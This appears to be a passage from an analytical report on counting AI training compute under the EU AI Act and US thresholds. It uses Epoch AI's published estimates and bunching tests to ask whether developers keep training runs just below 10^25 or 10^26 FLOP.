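| Fine-tuning by the developer | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including samples the developer throws away | No, if other developers could reuse the data |
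| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | No |
| Training the larger model in distillation | No | No, unless the two models train each other |
| Training several models and combining their parameters | Yes, all of them | Sometimes only the largest |
| Failed experiments | No | No |

If a developer generates 100 private samples and keeps the best 10 for training, the Commission counts the computation used to generate all 100. Generating data can account for a large part of the total. When DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 program for the board game Go, generating each move of a practice game took about 500 times as much computation as learning from it. An outsider who counted only the learning would have missed nearly all of the computation.

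A compute estimate can change tenfold depending on how combined models are counted. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. Under the Commission's rule, the total is 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest of the ten, which gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold. They acknowledge that developers could use this to hide compute, but had seen no evidence that it was likely to become common.

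They would also let developers leave out minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. The guidelines contain no such allowance. The Commission instead accepts any estimation method, provided the estimate is, in the developer's best judgement, within 30% of the correct figure.

Under this margin, a developer whose run took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could in good faith estimate it at 9.5 × 10^24, because 30% more than that is about 1.24 × 10^25. The estimate is below the threshold, so the developer would have no duty to notify the Commission, even without reducing the compute it used. Developers can't simply round down, since they must document their assumptions and keep tracking their actual usage. An honest error of 30% is also much easier to make before training, when the developer is still guessing how well its chips will perform, than afterwards, when it has the logs.

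The guidelines aren't legally binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer with a model near the threshold therefore can't be certain which computation counts.

### Why a filing and a public estimate can disagree

A public estimate can be below 10^25 when the legal total is above it. Epoch records fine-tuning in a separate column from the main training figure, and the formula based on parameters and training tokens leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training, the stages after the main run, took about 20% of the compute for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At that share, any model whose main run took more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP has a legal total above 10^25.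 A developer that used 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP on the main run would have to notify the Commission of about 1.06 × 10^25, while the public chart would show the model just below the threshold.

Distillation can cause the opposite error. Suppose a developer uses a very large model to train a smaller one, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP in all, including the compute used to generate any private data with the large model. The small model scores well on benchmarks because it learned from a better one. If the developer discloses nothing else, outsiders may impute 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too high by the method's average error. The public chart would then show the model above the threshold, even though its developer has no duty to notify anyone.

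Estimates based on chips can also be too high. An outsider who multiplies the size of a developer's cluster by the length of a project will include safety tests and abandoned experiments, which the Commission does not count.

### What developers disclose, and to whom

The AI Act gives regulators much more information than it gives the public. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content but don't have to publish their training compute. Companies that build products on a model receive documentation about its intended uses, technical specifications and training data, but the *General FAQ* does not list compute as part of that documentation.

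The AI Office can request technical documentation that includes the computational resources and energy a developer used. The Commission automatically receives a compute estimate, with an explanation of how the developer made it, only for models above 10^25 operations. Its records therefore cover models above the threshold better than those below it, much like Epoch's list. The Commission may have to request an estimate for a model just below the threshold, and developers of open models, who have the strongest motive to stay below it, may have no documentation to provide.

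Developers vary widely in what they publish voluntarily. Those that release their models openly often give the parameter count and the amount of training data, which is enough to use the design formula. Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek was the only company making reasoning models that had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute.

The Commission is now collecting more information, but outsiders see little of it. In late August 2026, it asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, and in October it was reviewing their answers, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. The Commission did not name the companies. Epoch's 2025 list includes only 12 developers. The Commission may know of many more companies above the threshold than Epoch did,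 or it may also have written to companies below the threshold.

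## Do published estimates cluster just below either threshold?

Nobody appears to have published a bunching test of AI training compute. Kumar and Manning warn that the rules could make companies less willing to release models above the thresholds, and Epoch AI notes that its forecast of model numbers leaves out any effect of regulation, but neither tested for such an effect. This report's counts below, made from Epoch's public tables, show somewhat more models just below 10^25 FLOP than just above it, no gap above that threshold, and hardly any models on either side of 10^26. Every model counted dates from before August 2025, when the EU's duties began, so the counts can only show whether developers were already limiting training compute in anticipation.

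### Counting the models

The models above the EU threshold come from Epoch's 2025 list, which gives compute figures for 25 of the 33. Those below it come from *Compute-intensive models*, an online table from Epoch's database. The table's newest entry is from March 2025. Each bin is a quarter of an order of magnitude wide, so it starts at about 1.8 times the compute of the one before.

Each pre-training run counts once. This removes five models below the threshold that developers built on an existing model, such as DeepSeek-R1, which shares its pre-training run with DeepSeek-V3. Three of the five would have been in the bin just under 10^25. The count also includes two models missing from the table, Yi Lightning from the Chinese start-up 01.AI and Meta's video generator Movie Gen. Epoch AI describes both as just under 10^25 FLOP, so they go in the bin just below the threshold.

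| Size of run (FLOP) | All models | Best-documented models | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2–5.6 × 10^24 | 9 | 4 | DeepSeek-V3, Falcon-180B, Claude 2 |
| 5.6 × 10^24 to 10^25 | 13 | 4 | Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Grok-1.5, Movie Gen |
| 1.0–1.8 × 10^25 | 8 | 3 | Inflection-2, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus |
| 1.8–3.2 × 10^25 | 6 | 3 | GPT-4, Grok-2 |
| 3.2–5.6 × 10^25 | 8 | 2 | Llama 3.1-405B, GPT-4o |
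| 5.6 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 1 | 0 | GPT-4.5 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 | 1 | Claude Opus 4, Grok-3 |

The third column keeps only models that Epoch labels "high-precision" on its list or "confident" in its database.

The bin just under the EU threshold holds the most models. Its neighbours hold 9 and 8, so about 8.5 would be normal and the excess is four or five. If developers were trimming runs to stay under the threshold, there should be a matching shortfall just above it, but there isn't. The next three bins hold 8, 6 and 8 models, and the counts don't drop until 5.6 × 10^25, far above the size at which trimming makes sense.

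Most of the 13 models are also too far below the threshold for a small cut in training compute to explain their position. Only Grok-1.5 and Reka Core have estimates within 20% below it. Six models have estimates between 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25: Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Saudi Aramco's Metabrain, Huawei's Pangu Ultra, Mistral Large and Zhipu's GLM-4. If developers had been cutting runs of 1.2 × 10^25 to 9.5 × 10^24, there would be more models just below the threshold than just above it. The others of the 13 with figures lie between 6 and 8 × 10^24. A developer that wanted to leave room for later training might well stop there, so their position doesn't rule out avoidance.

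Eight of the 13 models in this bin come from Meta, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Nvidia, all of which also have models above the threshold. Meta published Llama 3.1-70B, at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, on the same day as Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, so it was plainly not trying to stay out of the EU's higher class. Google's PaLM 2 dates from May 2023, seven months before the EU agreed on the threshold. The developers of the other five models, Reka Core, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, China Telecom's Telechat2-115B, Amazon Nova Pro and Yi Lightning, have no models above the threshold on Epoch's list. Any avoidance in this bin is most likely among those five.

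### Open models

Developers of open models have the strongest motive to stay below 10^25, and one pattern in the data at first seems to fit that motive. Of the 11 models with a figure in the bin just under the threshold, six have downloadable weights. Epoch's database records how seven of the eight models in the next bin up were released, and none of them is downloadable. A split this lopsided would arise by chance about one time in 40.

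This comparison is weak evidence for several reasons. It is one of many possible comparisons, and we chose it after seeing the data. Three of the six open models are Meta's. The EU exempts only models under a free and open-source licence, and Epoch marks all six except Qwen2.5-72B as having restrictions on use.

Open models were also much smaller than closed ones before the EU's rules could have had much influence. Rahman and colleagues found in April 2024 that 86% of the downloadable models in their dataset were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and that the largest, Falcon-180B, was trained with 3.8 × 10^24. Open models were still growing toward the 10^25 threshold, and a few passed it that summer, including Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B (1.8 × 10^25) in June and Llama 3.1-405B in July.

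### How easily a model changes bins

The errors in Epoch's estimates, already large in general, matter a good deal for the particular models near the line.

Epoch estimated the training compute of Llama 3.1-70B, one of the better-documented models, in two ways. It got 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP from the model's design and 9.98 × 10^24 from the hours its chips ran, and recorded the geometric mean, 7.9 × 10^24. It did the same for Llama 3 70B, where the chip-based figure was 9.8 × 10^24. The chip method alone would put both models within 2% of the EU threshold of 10^25, which would look like clear bunching, while the design method alone would put both 37% below it.

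Epoch uses the same numbers of chip-hours, parameters and training tokens for Llama 3.3 as for Llama 3.1-70B, but assumes that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed rather than 40%. The two models may come from the same pre-training run.

Epoch had almost no information about Grok-1.5, the model closest below the 10^25 threshold. It took the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between its estimates for Grok-1 and Grok-2, which are ten times apart. The estimate of 9.3 × 10^24 could as easily have been 6 × 10^24 or 1.5 × 10^25. The estimate for Reka Core assumes two months of training at 50% of peak speed, and assuming 60% would put it at the threshold.

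GLM-4's estimate of 1.2 × 10^25, just above the threshold, assumes the model has 200 billion parameters, a guess for which Epoch found no good source. With fewer than about 167 billion, the estimate would fall below 10^25. Epoch's 2025 list nevertheless labels it high-precision. The list gives the same label to ByteDance's Doubao-pro, even though the database labels that model speculative and its parameter count comes from a post on a Chinese investment site. A count limited to the best-documented models therefore still includes some guesswork.

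The table leaves out at least some of the 22 models that Epoch believes are below 10^25 operations but that might be above it, including the video generators Kling and Seedance. Some are probably already among the 13 models in the bin just below the threshold, since Epoch's range for GPT-4o mini runs from 3.2 × 10^24 to 2.05 × 10^25. If none were, and all 22 belonged in that bin, it would hold 35 models. The table also leaves out the eight models on the 2025 list that have no figure. Epoch judged that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 were above the threshold because they made better videos than Movie Gen and their developers had more chips. If all eight were only slightly above it, the bin just above the threshold would hold 16 models and the apparent excess below it would disappear.

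### Testing the split

The table gives the P value from an exact binomial test on the models within one bin of 10^25, assuming each is equally likely to fall above or below the threshold.

| Models counted | Below 10^25 | Above 10^25 | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with a compute figure | 11 | 8 | 0.32 |
| Adding Yi Lightning and Movie Gen | 13 | 8 | 0.19 |
| As above, with both Inflection models moved below | 15 | 6 | 0.04 |
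| Best-documented models only | 4 | 3 | 0.50 |

The result in the third row is significant at the usual 5% level. There is also a legal argument for it, since the AI Act treats a model at exactly 10^25 as below the threshold. But Inflection AI announced Inflection-2 in November 2023, before the EU had settled on 10^25, and described its compute only as approximately 10^25, so the model is hardly evidence that the company was avoiding the rule.

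The result is fragile in other ways. Judging from the bins on either side, a model in this window had about a 53% chance of being below the threshold, which raises P from 0.04 to 0.07. Treating Llama 3.3 and Llama 3.1-70B as one run also raises P, to 0.06.

Comparing models from before and after the EU agreed on its threshold might have helped, as it did for American public companies. But only nine models in the count date from 2023, and only two of those are in the bins next to 10^25, with PaLM 2 below and Inflection-2 above.

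### Placebo thresholds

Comparing the counts on either side of compute values with no legal meaning shows how often an uneven split occurs anyway. The placebos below are the other bin edges in the table, starting at 5.6 × 10^24. At much smaller values, the split would reflect how thoroughly Epoch searched for small models as much as how developers behaved.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models in the bin below | Models in the bin above | P |
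|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10^24 | 9 | 13 | 0.86 |
| **10^25 (EU AI Act)** | **13** | **8** | **0.19** |
| 1.8 × 10^25 | 8 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 3.2 × 10^25 | 6 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 5.6 × 10^25 | 8 | 1 | 0.02 |

The number of models drops most sharply at 5.6 × 10^25, where there is no regulatory threshold. The bin just below it contains eight models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B and three versions of Claude, and the bin just above it contains only GPT-4.5.

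An ordinary explanation for that drop is that few companies had trained anything larger by mid-2025. The test assumes that an estimate is equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold, which isn't true near the largest runs of the time. The EU threshold was only a little further from the largest runs. GPT-4o, the largest run of 2024 with a published estimate, used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than four times that threshold.

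### Comparison with past run sizes

Without a legal threshold, the number of models in each bin should rise fairly steadily as runs get smaller. Epoch AI found this pattern in notable models from 2010 to 2024 when it measured each run as a fraction of the largest at the time, with a few models close to the largest run and many far smaller.

The table roughly follows the same pattern. Going down from 10^26, the bins hold 1, 8, 6, 8, 13 and 9 models. The drop from 13 to 9 goes against the pattern. It could occur because developers avoiding the threshold added models to the bin of 13, or because the data covers the smaller models in the bin of 9 less completely.

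The shape of the distribution also varies between years. Epoch found no clear trend in it, but using one year's shape instead of another's could change a forecast by a factor of two. The bin below the EU threshold holds about one and a half times as many models as its neighbours, which is within that range.

The period also had unusually many large models. Epoch's historical median is three notable models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. The tables used here contain 26 models in that range from 2024 alone, partly because they aren't limited to notable ones. The EU's threshold fell in the middle of this group, so a high count in a bin there is not surprising.

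The EU agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023. During 2024, developers released an average of roughly two models a month above it, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Many of those training runs were probably already planned or under way when the EU agreed on the threshold, so this is only modest evidence that the coming law didn't deter developers.

### Around 10^26

Published estimates do not cluster just below the American threshold, because hardly any models are near it. The bin just below contains only GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the bin just above contains only Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch imputed the GPT-4.5 figure from benchmark scores. Its range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so that model could be on either side of the threshold.

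Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch estimated to have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The estimate, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, is far above the threshold. xAI released the model on 17 February 2025, four weeks after President Trump rescinded the order that had set the threshold. Epoch estimates that the largest runs of this period lasted about 100 days, so much of the training probably happened while the order was in force.

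The gap between Epoch's forecast and its count of models above 10^26 is weak evidence that developers avoided the threshold. In May 2025 Epoch expected about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026, and its published figures put three above that level: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. But most leading models released since then have no public compute figure, so some of the other seven may exist. Companies also had other reasons to hold back. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they were putting much of their compute into experiments with training methods, which researchers want to finish before committing to a very large run.

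### Models released since the duties began

We have the least information about the models needed to answer this question for the present laws. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes a table of models with release dates and capability scores but no training compute. Several of those models were released after Epoch's 2025 list ends.

| Model | Released | Public compute figure |
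|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | None |

Five of the six have no figure, including all four released after the EU's duties took effect on 2 August 2025. None of the six came out after California's law began to apply in January 2026. Epoch AI's interactive charts include only models with estimates, so the missing figures don't appear there as a gap.

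Some open models from the spring of 2025 can be added by calculation. The *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table of how developers trained their models, gives parameter counts and training tokens for several of them. The formula of 6 × active parameters × tokens gives these totals:

- Llama 4 Scout (April 2025): 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP
- Gemma 3 27B (March 2025): 2.3 × 10^24
- Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025): 2.2 × 10^24
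- OLMo 2 32B (February 2025): 1.2 × 10^24

All four models are below half the EU threshold. Only Scout is large enough for the table, and adding it would raise the lowest bin from 9 to 10 models, slightly reducing the excess in the bin above. All four also predate the duties, so they provide no evidence about behaviour since August 2025.

### What developers have said about their own models

Developers' statements could in principle show which side of a threshold a model is on, but few developers give an exact number. Among the 21 models in the two bins next to 10^25, Inflection-2 and Movie Gen seem to be the only ones whose developers reported a total, and Epoch describes Movie Gen's only as slightly under the threshold. Meta's paper on Llama 3 states the total for Llama 3.1-405B, which used more compute, although Epoch's 2025 list describes that figure as calculated. Our World in Data's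 *Notable AI models* charts Epoch's data with separate colours for reported and estimated compute, so a researcher could repeat the count with reported figures alone once there are enough of them.

Anthropic described the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet only as "a few tens of millions of dollars." If that means $20 million to $50 million, the two compute prices used earlier put the model between 1.3 and 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold and below the American one. Epoch's wider range reaches 10^26 only at its upper end. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, the model was probably under 10^26, but Epoch's central estimate of 3.4 × 10^25 is only about a third of that. A developer limiting a run to stay below the American threshold would have stopped much closer to it.

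Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and added that its training had not involved "a larger or more expensive model". This rules out keeping the model's total compute low by generating its training data with a much bigger model. He was writing in an essay about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose low training costs were then in the news, so he had a reason to stress how cheap Anthropic's model was. xAI had the opposite incentive when it advertised that Grok-3 had used about 15 times as much compute as Grok-2.

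Inflection AI's comparison of Inflection-2.5 with GPT-4 was also a boast about efficiency. It puts Inflection-2.5 below the EU threshold only if GPT-4 used less than 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A test of avoidance needs the size of the run the developer first planned, and none of these statements includes it. Official filings may not either, because a developer reports only the run it carries out. The figures in filings are also self-reported under both the EU and American compute rules, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

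## How much avoidance could the data reveal?

The counts from Epoch's tables show no clear cluster just below 10^25 FLOP. Developers may not be avoiding the threshold, but a test can also miss real avoidance if too few models lie near the threshold or the compute estimates are too inaccurate. Nobody seems to have published a calculation of the test's power, which is the chance that it would detect real avoidance, though the arithmetic is short enough to check by hand.

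### How many models the test needs

Take 12 models close to the threshold and suppose that nobody is avoiding it. Each model is then as likely to fall above as below, as in the binomial test. At least 10 must be below for the result to be significant at the 5% level, since

P(10 or more) = (66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.019,

while nine or more would happen 7.3% of the time.

Now suppose that half the developers that would have gone above 10^25 hold back. Each model has a 75% chance of being below, and the chance of finding at least 10 there is

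66 × 0.75^10 × 0.25² + 12 × 0.75^11 × 0.25 + 0.75^12 = 0.39.

The test would therefore miss avoidance on this scale 61% of the time, even if every compute figure were exactly right. With 40 models, finding 26 or more below the threshold would give P = 0.04, and the test would detect the same avoidance about 95% of the time.

A response this large is plausible at a threshold that firms care about. Under the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, US banks face extra rules once their assets pass $10 billion. Figures in Alvero (2022), *Three Essays in Financial Economics*, imply that among banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets, the share below the threshold rose from 48% before the Act to 70% afterwards. The rules cost banks near the threshold only about 0.4% of their annual profits.

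But many AI developers have no reason to reduce their training compute to stay below a threshold. There are 21 models within one bin of the EU threshold, and at least 15 would have to be below it for a significant result. If half the developers who would otherwise exceed the threshold stayed below it, the result would be significant 74% of the time. If only a third of them had a motive to stay below and half of those acted on it, the result would be significant 16% of the time.

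### What measurement error does to a cluster

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or 0.34 orders of magnitude. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the average absolute error is 0.80 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 0.34/0.80, or about 0.43 orders of magnitude.

A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is 0.046 orders of magnitude below the 10^25 threshold, about a tenth of a standard deviation of the estimation error, so its estimate would land above the threshold about 46% of the time. If several developers stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, about two-thirds of the estimates would fall between 3.3 × 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^25, and the rest would be further off.

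These results don't depend much on the exact error. Epoch's 2.2 is an average of ratios. If we instead calculate the standard deviation of its seven test estimates on the logarithmic scale, we get 0.36, and the chance of landing on the wrong side of the threshold is 45%.

Direct estimates, based on a model's design or the chips used to train it, are much better. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates for the same model differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the methods are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, each has a standard deviation of about 0.13 orders of magnitude. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations would then appear above the 10^25 threshold 36% of the time, compared with 12% for one trained with 7 × 10^24.

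In the invented example of 114 models, eight extra models sat in the bin just below 10^25, which was a tenth of an order of magnitude wide. Imputed compute estimates would put only about 9% of them in that bin, or less than one model. Imputation would also blur the gap above the threshold, which would reduce the number of ordinary models in the bin and cancel nearly all of the remaining excess.

### Both problems together

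To combine the two problems, suppose run sizes would be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale without avoidance, but half of the developers planning runs between 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP cut them to 9 × 10^24. A researcher counts the models whose estimated compute is within a factor of 1.8 of the threshold.

With exact figures, 75% of those models would be below the threshold. The share would be 58% with direct estimates and 50.6% with imputed estimates, almost the same as with no avoidance. Of the imputed estimates for developers that held back, 22% would be below the threshold and within a factor of 1.8 of it, 21% would be above it and within the same factor, and the rest would be further away. Even if every developer in that range held back, the share below the threshold would still be only 51% with imputed estimates.

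The table gives the chance of a significant result in each case. The first row corresponds to the seven best-documented models near the EU threshold, and the third to all 21 models near it.

| Models near the threshold | Number needed below | A quarter hold back, exact figures | Half hold back, exact figures | Half hold back, direct estimates | Half hold back, imputed estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
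| 7 | 7 | 4% | 13% | 2% | 1% |
| 12 | 10 | 11% | 39% | 6% | 2% |
| 21 | 15 | 27% | 74% | 14% | 4% |
| 40 | 26 | 44% | 95% | 22% | 5% |
| 100 | 59 | 80% | Over 99% | 43% | 6% |

The values in the last column are barely higher than the false-alarm rate, which is 1% to 4% for these sample sizes. A significant result from imputed estimates would therefore be nearly as likely without avoidance as with it.

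To have an 80% chance of detecting this much avoidance, a researcher would need about 270 models near the threshold if their compute were estimated directly, and tens of thousands if it were imputed. Epoch's 2025 list has 33 models above 10^25 operations.

### Errors that models share

These calculations overstate how much the data could reveal because they assume that the errors in the estimates are independent. An outsider who assumes the wrong chip utilisation for a developer will probably misjudge all of its models in the same direction. Suppose the 21 models came from seven developers with three models each, and each developer's models all fell on the same side of the threshold. Fifteen or more models would then fall below it whenever at least five of the seven developers were below. That would happen by chance 23% of the time, compared with the 4% that the binomial test gives.

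An estimation method can also bias all its estimates in the same direction. Epoch's seven test estimates were too high by a factor of about 1.4 on average (geometric mean). With so few comparisons this could be chance, but if it is typical, estimates for a real cluster at 9 × 10^24 would centre on about 1.3 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold. Adding more models estimated the same way would not correct this.

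Each developer's choices are also linked over time. In simulations with American household incomes, Marx showed that when one year's income depended on the previous year's, the standard method found nonexistent bunching in considerably more than 5% of trials. Marx also showed that the method generally can't identify the response, even at a notch, when people face the threshold in more than one period, as AI developers do with every new model.

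### Choosing the bins afterwards

A researcher who chooses bin widths after looking at the data can find a cluster that isn't there. Suppose they test the 5 models nearest the threshold, then the nearest 12, then the nearest 21, and report whichever result is significant. Each test alone gives a false alarm 2% to 4% of the time, but the chance of at least one false alarm across the three is about 7%. The increase is modest because the tests share models. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time.

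Deciding afterwards which models to count has a similar effect. In counts around the EU threshold, such decisions alone changed P from 0.32 to 0.04.

The bank data show that the choice of bins can change the estimate considerably even when banks do respond to the threshold. Using the conventional method, Alvero estimated that banks were willing to give up between 1% and 3% of their assets to stay below $10 billion, depending on the width of the bins and of the window around the threshold. A method that requires neither choice gave an estimate of 10%. Researchers can avoid choosing bins that favor a particular result by fixing them before they see the data, or they can report the result for every reasonable width.

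### Methods for blurred bunching

Economists have developed several methods for bunching that is spread out rather than sharp. The one that avoids choosing bins is called fuzzy bunching. It uses the cumulative distribution, the share of cases at or below each size, which bulges upwards near a threshold when firms move below it. If A is the area of the bulge and f₀ is the density expected at the threshold without the rule, the range of sizes over which firms hold back is

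Δ = √(2A / f₀).

The area A equals the amount by which bunching lowers the average size. Random errors that average to zero don't change A, but they make the bulge lower and wider.

Alvero tested fuzzy bunching on simulated samples of 500 banks, some of which shrank to avoid a rule. With a typical error of 4% in bank size, it recovered 98% of the true response. The conventional method recovered 63% when a computer chose the window and 16% when the window was narrow.

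The errors in those simulations were less than a tenth as large as the response. For AI models, the typical imputation error is 1.7 times as large as the range over which developers trimmed in the example. Suppose 40 models truly lie near the threshold, ten of them because developers cut runs that would have been above it. The average size falls by about 0.04 orders of magnitude, but with imputed estimates the uncertainty in that average is about 0.07. Detecting the fall reliably would take roughly 700 models, assuming the researcher knows what the average would have been without the law. If all the estimates were 1.4 times too high, the bias would be nearly four times as large as the fall and would hide it.

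Alvero treats the roughly 400 observations between $9 billion and $11 billion in the bank data as a small sample, but that is nearly 20 times the number of AI models within one bin of the EU threshold.

*Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) instead models why bunching spreads out. It assumes that people must choose their income from a limited set of opportunities, such as particular jobs or contracts. One extra number, the average distance between opportunities, describes how far the bunching spreads. AI developers face a similar constraint when they must rent chips in large blocks or for fixed periods.

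They tested this method on 1,000 simulated populations of 100,000 taxpayers at a kink, with a true elasticity of 0.3. The conventional method gave 0.24 on average, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than 10% of the time. Some of the excess fell outside the window, which pulled up the fitted curve and made the excess look smaller. Their own method gave 0.31, and its intervals contained the true value 95% of the time.

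At a notch, the conventional estimate was too high instead, because it assumes that everyone just above the threshold is unable to respond and scales up the bunching below it to compensate. In the worked example, the same correction raised the number of trimmed runs from 8 to 14, so 14 may be too many.

However, the model would help little with public compute figures. It allows for people who can't hit their target exactly, but they still know which side of the line they are on, so at a notch the number of cases drops sharply there. Errors in outsiders' estimates blur that drop.

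Researchers can also try to remove the errors before measuring the pile. Bertanha and colleagues point to a filtering method that Cattaneo, Jansson, Ma and Slemrod proposed in 2018, and *Bunching estimation of elasticities using Stata* (Bertanha, McCallum and colleagues, 2022) provides software with a filter of this kind. Filtering is most useful when a slightly smeared pile still has visible edges. With errors of 0.43 orders of magnitude, a pile at the EU threshold has no visible edges, and part of it would reach the American threshold.

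Density tests can be adapted to noisy data if a separate record shows which side of the threshold each case is really on, because the cases that appear on the wrong side show how large the errors are. An official list of models above 10^25 operations could provide part of such a record.

A more cautious option is to assume only a limit on the size of the errors and calculate the range of answers that fit the data. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) shows that with errors of this kind, the share of cases that bunch can only be bounded. For AI, the bounds are too wide to be useful. All 21 models are within a factor of 1.8 of the EU threshold, so if any estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2.2, the true share below the threshold could be anything from 0% to 100%.

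### What a null result means

Researchers often treat the lack of a significant result as evidence that nothing happened. *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design* (Fitzgerald, 2024) examines this mistake in studies that compare people just above and just below a cutoff. These studies are unreliable if people can choose their side, so researchers usually test for a jump in the number of people at the cutoff and proceed if they find no significant one. Fitzgerald reran 45 of these tests from 36 publications, and in over 44% of them the data could not rule out a jump of 50%.

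The alternative is an equivalence test, which *Equivalence Testing for Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hartman 2020) also applies to this kind of study. The researcher starts by assuming a sizeable effect and concludes that the effect is negligible only if the data are inconsistent with that assumption. A small or noisy sample therefore makes that conclusion harder to reach, whereas in the usual test it makes a finding of no effect more likely.

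This approach rules out very little when applied to the 13 models below the EU threshold and 8 above it. Even if every compute figure were exact, the split would be consistent at the 5% level with anything from no avoidance to 59% of developers trimming their runs to stay below the threshold. With direct estimates, the split would be consistent with every developer in the trimming range doing so, since that would put only 65% of models below the threshold. If nobody were avoiding the threshold, a researcher would need about 150 exactly measured models to have an 80% chance of ruling out a density 50% higher below the threshold than above it.

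A null result is also more convincing if the same test has found avoidance where it was known to exist. McCrary's *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* applied its density test to votes within the US House of Representatives, where sorting around the cutoff was expected, and to elections to the House, where it was not. The test found sorting only in the votes. There is no known case of developers avoiding a compute threshold, so a test for bunching there cannot be checked in the same way.

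A null result is stronger evidence against avoidance when the compute figures are more accurate. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that no developers avoided the threshold and that half of those who would otherwise have trained just above it held back. If a test on 21 exact figures found nothing significant, their probability of avoidance should fall from 50% to 21%. With direct estimates it should fall only to 47%, and with imputed estimates it should stay at 50%. The public data mix direct and imputed estimates, so finding no significant cluster in them is almost no evidence that developers ignore the threshold.

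## What else sets the size of a training run, and how could a regulatory effect be told apart?

Even a sharp cluster just below 10^25 FLOP would not prove that developers were avoiding the EU's duties. Chips, budgets and competition also push companies towards particular run sizes, and some of those sizes happen to be close to the thresholds. To isolate a law's effect, researchers need comparisons where avoidance and these other causes would produce different patterns.

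### How many chips a run takes

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs up to 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 35% utilisation, over 90 days, one chip completes

990 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP.

A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 3,700 chips, and one of 10^26 takes about 37,000. Epoch AI allows for utilisation of 20% to 60% in its forecasts, which would put the 10^25 run at 2,200 to 6,500 chips.

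Cloud companies rent out chips in standard blocks. Epoch AI reports that Amazon lets customers reserve 512 at first and Google up to 1,024. If developers kept doubling from there, 2,048 H100s would produce 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and 4,096 would produce 1.1 × 10^25, on either side of the EU threshold. An 80-day run on the larger cluster would total 9.8 × 10^24, so a run could land just below the threshold even if the developer never considered the law.

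However, runs that cluster for this reason should be spread widely. A four-month run uses twice as much compute as a two-month run on the same chips, and utilisation varies by a factor of three. A developer that trims a run to escape a rule can stop a few per cent below the threshold. A narrow pile just below 10^25 would therefore be stronger evidence of a regulatory effect than a broad hump around it. Public estimates are too rough to tell the two patterns apart, but developers' own figures could be precise enough.

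Companies can also run the same chips for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because better chips and algorithms become available in the meantime. A company with only 1,200 H100s would reach that limit at about 10^25 FLOP.

### What a company can rent at short notice

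Most developers outside the largest companies have limited budgets. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a company spending less than $30 million could rent its chips almost immediately, because cloud companies often rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks or months. Using 1,000 H100s for two months, for example, is enough for a run of about 10^24 FLOP. Companies that need tens of thousands of chips generally buy them, which takes about half a year, and clusters of hundreds of thousands often require a new data centre, which takes one to two years.

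Runs of 10^24 FLOP are therefore common. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, estimated that there were 50 to 100 models above that size in mid-2025.

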